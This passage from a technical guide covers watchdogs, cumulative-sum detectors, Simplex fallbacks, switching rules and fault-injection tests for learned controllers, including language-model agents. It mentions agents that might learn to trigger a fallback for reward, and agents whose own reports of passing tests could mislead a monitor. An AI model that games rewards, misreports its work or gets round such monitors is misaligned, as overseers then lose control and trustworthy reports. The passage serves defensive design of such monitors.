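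Movement budgets are more useful for settings that should rarely change. A language-model agent that raises a server's timeout by 5% at a time doubles it in 15 changes, though each change is small. The budget should measure movement from the value a person last approved, because a baseline that updates with the agent's own changes will shift with them.

### Comparing the agent with a simple model

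The watchdog can also compare the agent's command with that of a simple rule, which the fallback controller can often supply. For the valve, the rule could take the balance position, which the watchdog works out from a heat meter, and add 10 points for each degree the room is above target. A healthy agent won't match the rule exactly, but its command should sometimes be above the rule's and sometimes below. If the agent is stuck at 52%, its command is 2 points above the rule's at first, and the gap grows as the room cools and the rule starts to close the valve.

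Comparing the measured temperature with a model's prediction is a different check, and it would miss this fault because the room cools just as the model predicts for a valve at 52%. A watchdog still needs both checks, because this one finds sticking valves and faulty thermometers.

Testing an agent directly can reveal drift sooner than only watching it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) compares two monitors on a simulated decision-making policy that starts to drift. The monitor that only observed costs and decisions raised its first alarm after 55 periods, while the one that could also query the policy took 7. The policy's hard position limit also took effect more often, which was another sign of the drift.

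### Adding up small differences

A *cumulative-sum* detector, or CUSUM, adds up differences that are too small to matter one by one. With d for the agent's command minus the expected one, it updates a running total S at every action:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + d − b), with a trip when S exceeds τ.

The bias b keeps ordinary differences from accumulating. The max prevents a long run of negative differences from offsetting a later error. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a two-sided version, which keeps a second total with −d in place of d. The watchdog should trip when either total passes the threshold.

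In this trace, b is 1 point and τ is 10. The agent is healthy until time 0 and then holds the valve at 52%.

| Time | Difference d | d − b | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 s | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −20 s | +2.4 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| −10 s | −1.6 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 0 s | +2.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 s | +2.4 | +1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 s | +2.8 | +1.8 | 4.2 |
| 30 s | +3.2 | +2.2 | 6.4 |
| 40 s | +3.6 | +2.6 | 9.0 |
| 50 s | +4.0 | +3.0 | 12.0 (trip) |

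The watchdog trips after 50 seconds, when the room is only 0.2 °C too cold. A higher threshold delays the trip but makes false trips much rarer. The next table assumes that a healthy agent's differences are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The false-trip times come from a standard approximation for a two-sided CUSUM.

| Threshold τ | Time to trip | Room temperature at the trip | Average time between false trips |
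|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 s | 0.2 °C too cold | 1.3 hours |
| 20 | 80 s | 0.32 °C too cold | 8 days |
| 30 | 100 s | 0.4 °C too cold | 3 years |

An extra 50 seconds is worth adding to go from a false trip every hour or so to one every few years. Real differences tend to resemble the ones just before them, which makes false trips more common than this, so engineers still have to check the threshold against logs of normal operation.

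*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives a method for choosing the bias and the threshold. Its CUSUM adds up squared prediction errors, scaled by the expected noise. When nothing is wrong, the scaled squared error averages the number of sensors, so the bias has to be larger than that number to keep the total from climbing. In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, a bias 5% above the minimum needed a threshold of 12.3 to keep false alarms to 2% of samples. With twice the minimum bias, a threshold of 4.1 was enough, but a larger bias also hides larger errors. A 2% rate would be far too high for the valve, because it would cause a false trip about every eight minutes.

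The detector can count actions or seconds, and the choice matters a lot for language-model agents. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 coding-agent runs with intervals of 0 to 600 seconds between actions. A CUSUM that counted failed actions raised the same alarms at every interval. A monitor whose total halved every 150 seconds stayed in alarm when actions followed each other immediately, but never reached its threshold at intervals of 60 seconds or more. The CUSUM's alarms were not necessarily useful, because at its settings two failures in a row were enough to trigger one. For the valve, harm builds up per second, so if the control interval changes, the detector should weight each difference by how long it lasted.

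Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several tests to agree. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a drift alarm that sounds only when three different statistical tests all detect drift, which delays the alarm slightly. However, if any one of the tests can't detect a particular fault, the alarm won't sound for that fault.

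### How much damage is possible while the detector is silent

Security researchers calculate which states an attacker could drive a system into without triggering an alarm. Like the calculations for actuator limits, these also cover accidental faults. Anand and colleagues describe several ways to express the result, including the volume of the reachable set, its distance from a region that matters for safety, and the largest possible deviation.

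How far an unnoticed error moves the system depends largely on whether the system recovers by itself. In the room that loses a tenth of its temperature deviation in each interval, a 1-point valve error shifts the temperature by at most 0.2 °C, whereas in the original room the same error makes the temperature keep drifting.

Murguia and Ruths derive bounds that follow the same pattern. They describe how wrong the system's estimate of its own state can become without an alarm, and they apply only to systems that are stable without control. In the reactor simulation, with both detectors set to 2% false alarms, a test that used one sample at a time had a bound 1.28 times as large as the CUSUM's. Using past samples, as the CUSUM does, therefore gave a modest advantage.

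In *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017), Murguia and Ruths show that monitoring only the alarm rate may leave no useful bound on the damage. They suggest also checking the average and spread of the prediction errors. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test for errors that keep falling on the same side of zero, which should not happen when the system is working properly.

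Engineers can also shrink the reachable set by making the estimator rely less on its sensors. An estimator that ignores every measurement is unaffected by interference but useless, so the redesign needs a minimum standard for normal performance. *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2018) calculates the set separately for each combination of compromised sensors, which helps an operator decide which sensors to protect first.

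Most of this mathematics assumes a linear system. Anand and colleagues list comparable measures for nonlinear systems as an open problem, so an engineer with a neural network in the loop can use the bounds as a guide but not as a guarantee.

### Filtering the commands

Some damage can always go undetected. An *input filter* between the controller and the actuators reduces the possible undetected damage by changing the commands. Fixed actuator limits, such as those of Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, restrict a command's size at every moment, but a filter can treat brief and lasting commands differently.

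For the valve, the filter could keep a running average of the agent's requests, with a time constant of 50 seconds, and pass on only the difference between the latest request and that average. A conventional controller would supply the baseline. A steady 2-point error then fades, and shifts the temperature by 0.002 × 2 × 50 = 0.2 °C in total. If requests must stay within 10 points of the baseline and the filter starts at rest, no sequence of requests can shift the temperature by more than 0.002 × 10 × 50 = 1 °C. A value limit alone does not bound the shift in this room. The drawback is that the agent can make only temporary corrections, so the conventional controller has to handle lasting changes in heat load.

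In *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021), Escudero, Murguia and colleagues use optimisation to design such filters. They look for a filter that keeps every reachable state inside the safe set while holding the difference between the original and filtered commands below a chosen level. In a simulated system with two actuators, adding the filter brought the calculated bound on the reachable states from partly outside the safe set to entirely inside it.

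They argue that this is less restrictive than a fixed limit, but the example supports this only weakly, because the published filter passes a little under half of each command at nearly all speeds. The method also requires a plant that is stable by itself. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to find a filter doesn't prove that none exists. Any filter changes the loop the agent was trained in, so the loop needs a new oscillation check.

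### When someone provokes the trips

If a watchdog is sensitive, someone who can influence its measurements may be able to trigger trips on purpose and keep the system on its less capable fallback. The system stays safe, but it loses the performance that justified using the agent.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies this in mobile networks, where a learned controller balances load between cells and the watchdog relies partly on reports from handsets. In one simulation, a watchdog that trusted a single estimate of the load never tripped, and the load deviation reached 53 times its limit. Another watchdog considered every state consistent with the readings and tripped if any of them was too close to the limit. It kept the peak deviation at 58% of the limit, but the attack still forced the system onto its fallback. Al-Eryani concludes that the design turns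 a safety failure into a loss of availability, and that an attacker who can push the system to the trip point can still choose when it switches to the fallback.

Independent sensors help most. The simulated network had six measurements from handsets, plus some counters inside the base stations that handsets could not falsify. The watchdog could tolerate one corrupted handset measurement with two counters, and all six with three, because three counters were enough to work out the state of the network. The underlying theorem assumes noise-free measurements. Placement also mattered. Two neighbouring counters did better than two far apart, so sensor positions are worth calculating instead of just spreading the sensors out.

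The watchdog's settings need protection from the agent and from anyone who can reach the agent's network. A second person should approve each change to the thresholds, the bias or the reference model. Operators will be tempted to raise the threshold after a series of unexplained trips, but they should find the cause first, because a higher threshold lets errors do more damage undetected.

Trip records make slow errors easier to catch. Each record should include the condition that caused the trip, the readings from every sensor, the agent's recent commands and the current settings, and it should be stored where the agent can't edit it. If the watchdog keeps tripping while an independent sensor shows normal conditions, the fault is probably in the measurement rather than the agent. There should be a separate alarm for total time on the fallback, since many short trips can add up to most of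 a day.

### When the agent and the watchdog trust the same sensor

A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables several protections at once. Suppose the valve's thermometer drifts, so its reading rises by 0.004 °C per second relative to the true temperature. The agent opens the valve to 52% to keep the reading on target. The display shows the target temperature while the room cools by 2 °C in 500 seconds.

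A temperature range won't catch this, because the reading stays at the target. The CUSUM will catch it if the balance position comes from a heat meter. The rule then gives 50% while the agent sends 52%, and with a threshold of 10 the watchdog trips after 100 seconds. If the watchdog instead estimates the heat load from the same thermometer, its estimate rises and the rule also gives 52%. The difference is then zero, so the watchdog doesn't trip. Even a trip might not help, since a thermostat fallback that reads the faulty thermometer will cool the room just as the agent did.

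With a second thermometer, the watchdog can detect that the readings disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading, which stays reliable if any one of them fails. But identical thermometers from the same batch may all drift together, and any that share a power supply can fail together. A different kind of measurement, such as the temperature of the returning cooling water, is less likely to share the fault. The fallback should also have a mode that doesn't need the suspect sensor, even if that is only a fixed opening and a call to an operator.

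For language-model agents, the shared sensor is often the agent's own account of its work. Al-Eryani shows that a watchdog that reads only agents' messages can't tolerate even one corrupted source, however well it detects honest mistakes. A coding agent's watchdog should therefore run the tests itself, from files the agent can't edit, rather than rely on the agent's report that they passed.

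## Switching to the fallback and back

A trip helps only if the fallback can keep the system safe when it starts from the state the agent left behind. The designer has to choose a fallback, set the trip to happen early enough for the fallback to work, and decide when the agent may take over again.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Suits | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last action | A lost message or a short pause | The last action was the mistake, or conditions change |
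| Move to a preset value | Systems with one setting that is safe from most states | The safe setting has shifted, or the system needs active correction |
| Conventional controller | Systems that need constant correction | Its sensor is faulty, or the system is outside the range it can handle |
| Stop | Vehicles, robots and software tasks that can wait | Standing still is dangerous, or the task is half finished |
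| Call a person | Decisions that need judgement | Harm arrives before the person does |

Holding the cooling valve at its last action is reasonable for an interval or two. But if that action was 60%, the room can reach its 2 °C limit in 100 seconds. Switching to a preset 50% stops the drift only while the heat load stays the same.

Some preset fallbacks can prevent a harm but not undo it. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated an artificial pancreas whose fallback turns off the insulin pump. The system cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the watchdog has to block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. The fallback also protects only against low blood sugar. If the pump stayed off, blood sugar would eventually rise too high.

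In computing systems, an old rule of thumb often makes a good fallback. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulated a load balancer that kept learning while it distributed requests among ten servers. When any server's queue exceeded 100 requests, a simple rule took over and sent each request to the shortest queue. The workload changed abruptly three times, and each time the agent's existing policy overfilled a queue and the fallback drained it. No queue reached 300 requests, and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. Without the fallback, the system collapsed. The rule works only while the servers have enough capacity for the total load.

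Which fallback is safe depends on the machine and what it is doing. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can often come to rest somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs a circular path it can keep flying and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. The F-16's automatic recovery does not engage during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. For a language-model agent, stopping is usually safe between tasks but not halfway through a database migration, so the harness should complete or undo the current step before stopping.

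If the fallback is a person, the system nearly always needs another fallback to cover the wait. An operator who takes five minutes to respond can't help when the valve has only 100 seconds left. The valve could therefore have several fallbacks, used in order: hold the last action until it expires, switch to a conventional controller, use a fixed opening if the thermometer is suspect, and call an operator whenever the problem persists.

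### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It combines an agent that nobody has verified with a fallback that engineers have verified and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control interval:

1. The decision module reads the state of the system.
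2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The decision module predicts the state that this action would produce by the next opportunity to intervene.
4. If that state is in the recoverable set, the decision module sends the action to the actuator.
5. Otherwise it discards the action and connects the fallback.

Phan and colleagues define the recoverable set as a set of safe states in which the fallback's action always leads to another state in the set. If the fallback takes over inside the set, it therefore keeps the system there.

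In one example, a simulated rover brakes as its fallback. The rover travels at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. It must also stay 0.2 m from obstacles, with another 0.01 m for blind spots between its sensors. At full speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. The rover can travel 0.08 m between decisions, so the decision module simulates one step ahead before it accepts an action.

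For the valve, suppose the fallback moves at 0.5 points per second. If the valve is e points too far open, it takes 2e seconds to return to balance and is e/2 points off on average. The room cools by 0.002 × (e/2) × 2e = 0.002e² °C in that time. If the room is already d °C too cold, the state is recoverable when

d + 0.002e² ≤ 2.

The switching test has to allow for more than this. An accepted action stays in force for 10 seconds until the next test, and switching takes another 2 seconds. In those 12 seconds the room cools by a further 0.024e °C, so the decision module should accept a request only if

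d + 0.024e + 0.002e² ≤ 2.

The table applies this test when the room is 1 °C too cold and the valve is at 50%.

| Requested position | Cooling in 12 s | Cooling during the return | Coldest point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.12 °C | 0.05 °C | 1.17 °C below target | Accept |
| 60% | 0.24 °C | 0.2 °C | 1.44 °C below target | Accept |
| 65% | 0.36 °C | 0.45 °C | 1.81 °C below target | Accept |
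| 70% | 0.48 °C | 0.8 °C | 2.28 °C below target | Refuse |

A test of only the present state would accept 70%, because the room is still recoverable at that moment, but ten seconds later it would not be. With the full test, the fallback always has enough margin when it takes over, because the previous test already allowed for the wait and the return. The calculation assumes exact readings and a steady heat load, so the designer should add the largest likely error in each to the left-hand side.

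### What a verified fallback costs

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. To find the recoverable set, they simulated the fallback, a simple steering rule, on 100 random paths from each of 11,907 starting states. Within the set they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. It can travel 0.05 m in one control period, so they lowered the boundary to 0.631 m.

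They then paired the fallback with a fully trained agent and with one whose training they had cut short. The table shows simulated results on a track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained agent alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Half-trained agent with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained agent alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained agent with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
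| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Both agents broke the 1 m limit on their own, but neither did with the fallback. Still, the deviation of 0.936 m was well above the predicted maximum, because the random paths used to calculate the recoverable set had not included such sharp corners.

The agent also contributed almost nothing on this track. The fully trained agent with its fallback was hardly faster than the fallback alone, and less accurate. A conventional controller averaged 0.949 m/s and stayed within 0.734 m. Engineers should make this comparison before they build a switch, because a cautious fallback that often takes over can cancel the agent's advantage.

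### Checking a plan at run time

Verifying a fallback in advance can be very hard for a complex system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. Their decision module always keeps a plan that it has already checked:

1. The agent proposes its next command.
2. A planner, which may itself be faulty, adds further commands to make a complete plan that begins with the agent's command.
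3. The decision module simulates the plan and checks that the system stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely afterwards.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
5. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last stored plan.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. A bad agent and a bad planner can therefore make the system useless but not unsafe. This safety proof assumes that the simulation model is right, including the range of possible disturbances.

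In one test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived while staying at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7. In another test, neural networks steered simulated F-16s. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them more than 5,300 feet apart, though only 1,500 was required, and Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes.

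The method needs a lot of computing. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so in the 2 seconds between decisions it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for a group of 15 aircraft. A real system of that size would need faster code or more processors.

Advance verification does the difficult analysis at the design stage, so the controller needs only a quick test during operation. It suits the valve, whose recoverable set can be written in one line. Run-time checking suits systems with too many possible situations to analyse beforehand, and it can adapt when obstacles move or the model changes. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they are made.

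A stored plan must also end in a safe state. For a car, Mehmood and colleagues suggest stopping at the side of the road. But Mao and colleagues cite self-driving as a case with no guaranteed-safe fallback, and a roadside stop requires a clear roadside. For the valve, a plan that ends at a fixed 50% is safe only until the heat load changes, so it should end by switching to a conventional controller.

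### A smooth handover

A fallback that has been idle may start with a sudden jump. Take the conventional rule from the windup example, which opens the valve by 10 points per degree above target and adds the integrator's output, I:

valve = 50 + 10 × (°C above target) + I.

Suppose the valve is at 62% and the room is 0.4 °C too warm. If I is still at an old value of −12, the rule starts at 42% and moves the valve 20 points at once. The standard remedy is to set I so that the rule's first output equals the applied action, which here means I = 62 − 50 − 4 = 8. The fallback can update this value continuously while the agent controls the valve.

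This remedy is wrong when the applied action caused the trip. If the agent has opened the valve to 80% with the room on target, the same calculation gives I = 30, and the fallback starts with 80% as its balance point. The room then cools to 1.9 °C below target before it recovers. It is safer to start the valve's position from the applied action and the integrator from a trusted estimate of the balance point. If the valve can then return at 2 points per second, the room cools by only about 0.45 °C.

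That speed might exceed the agent's limit, but the k² calculation already gave one reason to exempt the fallback from that limit, and the switching test gives another. When the room is on target, the test can accept requests up to 26 points from balance if the fallback moves at 0.5 points per second, and up to 43 points if it moves at 2 points per second. A faster fallback therefore gives the agent more freedom, as long as the pipes and valve can withstand the speed.

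Another way to avoid a jump is to blend the two commands and gradually shift the weight from one to the other. The blend needs its own safety check, because a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the agent steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, steering by the average leads straight into it.

### When the agent may take over again

In the original Simplex designs, a trip disabled the agent until a person re-enabled it. Engineers call this *latching*. The opposite is to return control to the agent as soon as the trip condition clears. The F-16's recovery system is in between: it holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, then releases control automatically.

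Latching suits faults that could do serious harm if they happened again. Automatic return suits trips with minor consequences and fallbacks that can't control the system for long. LoopRoute, for instance, returns control after two actions without any test. But automatic return with a single threshold can make control alternate between the agent and the fallback. Suppose the agent is stuck at 60%, the watchdog compares the temperature with a threshold of 1.5 °C every 10 seconds, and the fallback sets the valve to 40% while the room is too cold.

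| Time | Room | In charge | Valve for the next 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.4 °C too cold | Agent | 60% |
| 10 s | 1.6 °C too cold | Fallback, after a trip | 40% |
| 20 s | 1.4 °C too cold | Agent, after a return | 60% |
| 30 s | 1.6 °C too cold | Fallback, after a trip | 40% |
| 40 s | 1.4 °C too cold | Agent, after a return | 60% |

The temperature stays within its limit, but the valve jumps 20 points every 10 seconds and the watchdog trips 180 times an hour. Using separate thresholds for the trip and the return, known as *hysteresis*, makes the switching less frequent. A hold time reduces it further, and a cap on the number of trips stops it.

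| Return rule | Trips per hour |
|---|---|
| Return below 1.5 °C | 180 |
| Return below 0.5 °C | 30 |
| Return below 0.5 °C, after at least 10 minutes | About 5 |
| The same, but latch on the third trip within an hour | 3, then none until a person resets it |

With the cap, the agent loses control permanently about 23 minutes after the first trip. The right cap depends on how often a healthy agent trips. If false trips normally come days apart, three in an hour are very unlikely to happen by chance.

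Fast switching can also make a system unstable even if both controllers are stable. Suppose that after each switch the deviation may first grow to 1.2 times its size before it shrinks, so that after t seconds it is at most

1.2 × e^(−0.02t) × the deviation at the switch.

If every switch comes at the worst moment, the deviation doubles after four switches. If the hold time is longer than ln(1.2)/0.02, or about 9 seconds, the deviation always shrinks from one switch to the next. Jäger and colleagues set their hold time to 12.45 seconds, the longest their fallback took to return the robot to its path.

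A hold time should delay only the return to the agent. Calculating a hold time requires a bound for both controllers, and a neural network rarely comes with one. If the agent also had a guaranteed minimum time in charge, the watchdog couldn't switch to the fallback until that time was up, even if the agent was making mistakes.

### Neural Simplex and retraining

Phan and colleagues proposed two rules in 2019 for returning control to the agent. Under the simpler one, their rover returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, about twice the trip distance at full speed. This margin rules out another trip for the next four steps. The second rule simulates the agent in control for a number of steps and returns control only if no trip occurs in the simulation. Because the second rule accounts for the agent's actual behaviour, an agent stuck at 60% would fail it if the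 simulation ran long enough.

While the fallback controls the system, the agent keeps proposing actions, but they are not executed. This is called *shadow mode*. Neural Simplex uses these proposals to retrain the agent, with a large penalty for any that would take the system out of the recoverable set. The rover's watchdog tripped in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the agent received 70,974 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested each version of the agent from the same 1,000 starting positions, without a fallback.

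| Updates | Met the trip condition | Reached the target | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 70,974 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for 3 million samples helped less, probably because most of them came from situations the agent already handled well. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the result is weak evidence of how much retraining helps in a new environment.

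The penalty is essential. In a separate pendulum experiment, the researchers trained agents on the fallback's corrections instead of the agents' own refused actions. Those agents proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while agents that received a penalty for their refused actions never did. Mao and colleagues found a related problem in their load balancer. Early in training, the fallback earned better rewards than the agent's random actions, so without a penalty the agent would have learned to overfill queues to trigger the fallback.

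### Work from 2025

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for two real machines. Each ran the neural network and the safety functions on one chip but under separate operating systems, so a crash or an attack on one side could not reach the other.

The first machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. Its watchdog calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds, with 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The watchdog switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the agent when it fell to 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the deviation had to shrink to about a third of its value at the first switch before the agent could resume. When somebody pushed the rod, the agent began to lose control of it, the fallback recovered it, and the agent took over again.

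This watchdog tests the pendulum's current state rather than a predicted one. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set between checks. They left out the prediction because computing time was short, with the slowest measured cycle taking 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. They never saw such a failure, but their experiments can't rule one out.

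The second machine was a rover with three zones around it. An obstacle in the outer zone limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped it until an operator acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a box in front of the rover, the stop triggered within one 100-millisecond cycle. They made the zones smaller at the sides than in front because larger side zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about 2 m wide.

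Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, need no model of the system to decide when to switch. They use the agent's critic, which here estimates the total reward still to come from a given state. The wrapper remembers the best estimate so far and works as follows:

- If the current estimate beats the record by at least a small amount ν, the agent acts and the record rises.
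- Otherwise the agent still acts with probability p × λᵗ, where t is the step number and λ is slightly below 1. The fallback acts the rest of the time.

If the critic's estimates have an upper limit, the record can rise only a finite number of times. The random permissions also eventually stop, because their probability shrinks towards zero. After that, only the fallback acts, so if the fallback reaches the goal with a certain probability from every state, the whole system does too.

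The guarantee therefore comes from phasing out the agent, and it may take effect too late to matter. In the boldest setting (p = 0.95, λ = 0.9999), the agent still acted 86% of the time at step 1,000, the end of the longest tests, even when the estimate had not improved. In the most cautious setting (p = 0), the wrapper reached the goal in all 30 trials of every experiment, but it earned less reward than the bolder settings once the agent was well trained. The tests covered two simulated balancing tasks.

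The basic theorem is about reaching a goal and allows any detour, so it doesn't ensure safety on the way. It also assumes a fallback that succeeds from every state, which a car about to hit a wall does not have. The wrapper suits systems that can always recover, while Simplex is the better choice where recovery from some states is impossible.

### Guardrails in an operating system

Saxena and colleagues propose a standard format for switching rules inside an operating system. Each *guardrail* has three parts:

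- A **trigger** sets when to check, either at regular intervals or whenever a particular function runs.
- A **rule** states what must be true, such as a delay below 20 milliseconds.
- An **action** follows if the rule fails. The system can report the problem, replace the model with a known-safe function, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other tasks.

Their example guardrail monitors LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a flash drive will respond slowly. If the model predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to another drive that holds the same data. A wrong prediction can leave the request waiting at a slow drive. The guardrail checks once a second how often this happens. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail disables the model and the system returns to its default behaviour. In their test, the average delay fell after the guardrail triggered.

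The published rule turns the model off but never turns it back on, so the shutoff in effect latches. Turning the model back on automatically would require running it in shadow mode, because its error rate can't be measured from requests it no longer handles.

The researchers' warning about checks that trigger each other also applies to guardrails. For example, one guardrail might respond to slow answers by sending every request to two servers, while another responds to high load by turning the duplicates off. Under heavy demand, each correction creates the condition that triggers the other. Hysteresis on each guardrail slows the cycle but may not stop it. A single decision module with a fixed order of priority can stop it, for example by never allowing duplicates above a certain load. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical danger first, but the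 aircraft may leave its permitted airspace while avoiding the ground. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the airspace boundary.

### Switching too often or too late

Frequent switching reduces performance, wears out actuators and interrupts the task. It also makes operators trust the system less. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Engineers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights, the engineers derived a rule that the system should intervene only with less than 1.5 seconds left.

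Switching late does little harm while the system is still in the recoverable set, but once the system leaves that set, no fallback can help. The valve test shows how quickly this can happen. With the valve at 70%, waiting one more interval cools the room by another 0.4 °C, a fifth of the allowed departure.

The balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, since passengers can take the stairs after a false alarm. For the cooled room, suppose each false trip wastes €2 of energy and one late trip spoils €20,000 of stock. On cost alone, it would be acceptable to have 10,000 false trips to prevent one late one, but the operator would have switched off the watchdog long before that. Improving the fallback is often more worthwhile than adjusting the thresholds. A faster, more capable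 fallback reduces the harm from each false trip and enlarges the recoverable set, which lets the watchdog wait longer.

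## Testing the watchdog with injected faults

A watchdog may go months without triggering, so a fault in the watchdog, the switch or the fallback can stay hidden. Engineers can find such faults sooner by deliberately injecting a fault for the watchdog to catch. They choose which fault to inject, when, and under what conditions, then compare the outcome with the design calculations.

### Five stages

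Tests should start where mistakes are cheap and move towards the real system.

1. Replay logs. Run the watchdog on recorded commands and measurements from normal operation and count its trips. Then add faults to copies of the logs and see which ones it detects.
2. Simulate the whole loop. The agent, limiter, watchdog, fallback and a model of the room run together, so a trip changes what happens next. This stage can include thousands of runs and faults that would damage real equipment.
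3. Run the watchdog without authority. It reads live data and records when it would have tripped, but the switch ignores it.
4. Test on hardware. Inject faults into the real system, starting with small ones, with an independent stop within reach.
5. Repeat the tests in service, because parts wear out and people change settings.

Replay can't show how well the fallback works, because the recording continues as if the trip had never happened. The third stage gives the first realistic count of false trips, but tight value limits, an operator or some other safeguard has to protect the system during it. Testing restarts from the first stage whenever the agent, the threshold or the control interval changes.

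The injector is itself a hazard because it can send bad commands to a real valve. It should stop automatically after a set time, and engineers should disconnect it during normal operation.

### Nine faults for the valve

The next table uses the cooling valve with these settings, most of them from earlier calculations:

- The agent can set the valve between 40% and 60% and move it 5 points per action.
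- The timer runs out 30 seconds after the last valid command, and a command expires 35 seconds after its measurement.
- The reversal counter trips at the fourth reversal of at least 5 points within six minutes.
- The cumulative-sum detector compares the command in force with the simple rule every 10 seconds, with a bias of 1 point and a threshold of 30.
- The fallback is a conventional controller that can use the valve's full range and moves it at 2 points per second.

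| Fault | Where to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme output | After the model: request 100% every time | The limiter sends 55%, then 60%. The cumulative-sum detector trips 30 s after the first bad command |
| Alternating output | After the model: request 60% and 40% in turn | The reversal counter trips after 40 s |
| Frozen output | After the model: repeat 60% with fresh timestamps while the room is on target | The cumulative-sum detector trips after 20 s |
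| Delay | Before the model: hold every reading back for 60 s | The acting loop discards the expired commands and connects the fallback when the last valid one expires |
| Invalid number | After the model: send an empty value, text or "not a number" | The limiter rejects it without restarting the timer, which trips within 31 s of the last valid command |
| Bad sensor | At the thermometer, before its signal splits: add 0.004 °C per second | The cumulative-sum detector, using a heat meter, trips after 300 s. The fallback ignores the thermometer |
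| Dead agent | Kill the process, suspend it, or cut its network link | The timer trips within 31 s of the last valid command |
| Dead watchdog | Stop its process, then cut its power | The switch connects the fallback when the watchdog's own heartbeat stops |
| Failed fallback | Stop the conventional controller, then cause a trip | The valve moves to the last trusted balance position and an operator gets a call |

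"Not a number" is a value that computers use for the result of an impossible calculation. Checking whether it is above or below any number gives "false". A limiter that checks only whether the request is above 60 or below 40 will get "false" both times and send the value to the valve.

Each row names the protection that should respond when the other detectors are switched off. When they are all on, one detector can hide a fault in another. Suppose the agent alternates between requesting 60% for a minute and 40% for a minute. The cumulative-sum detector trips after 30 seconds, long before the fourth reversal, so the test would pass even if the reversal counter were broken. Engineers should test each detector alone first and then all of them together.

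An injected fault may also have no effect. If the agent's output freezes at 50% while the room is on target and the heat load is steady, 50% is still the right command. If the watchdog doesn't trip in that case, we learn nothing about whether it works.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in 1,191 test runs of language-model agents. In one of its faults, an airline's booking tool reports a change as successful without making it. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again, but it does so before telling the customer in some runs, afterwards in others and never in the rest. Across all the faults, the agent relied on the false information and also received evidence against it at some point in 44 runs. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these, so it would be misleading to count all 44 as cases of ignored evidence.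 A test record should include the conditions each run produced, such as the valve's position and the heat load, as well as the fault the tester intended.

### Faults for language-model agents

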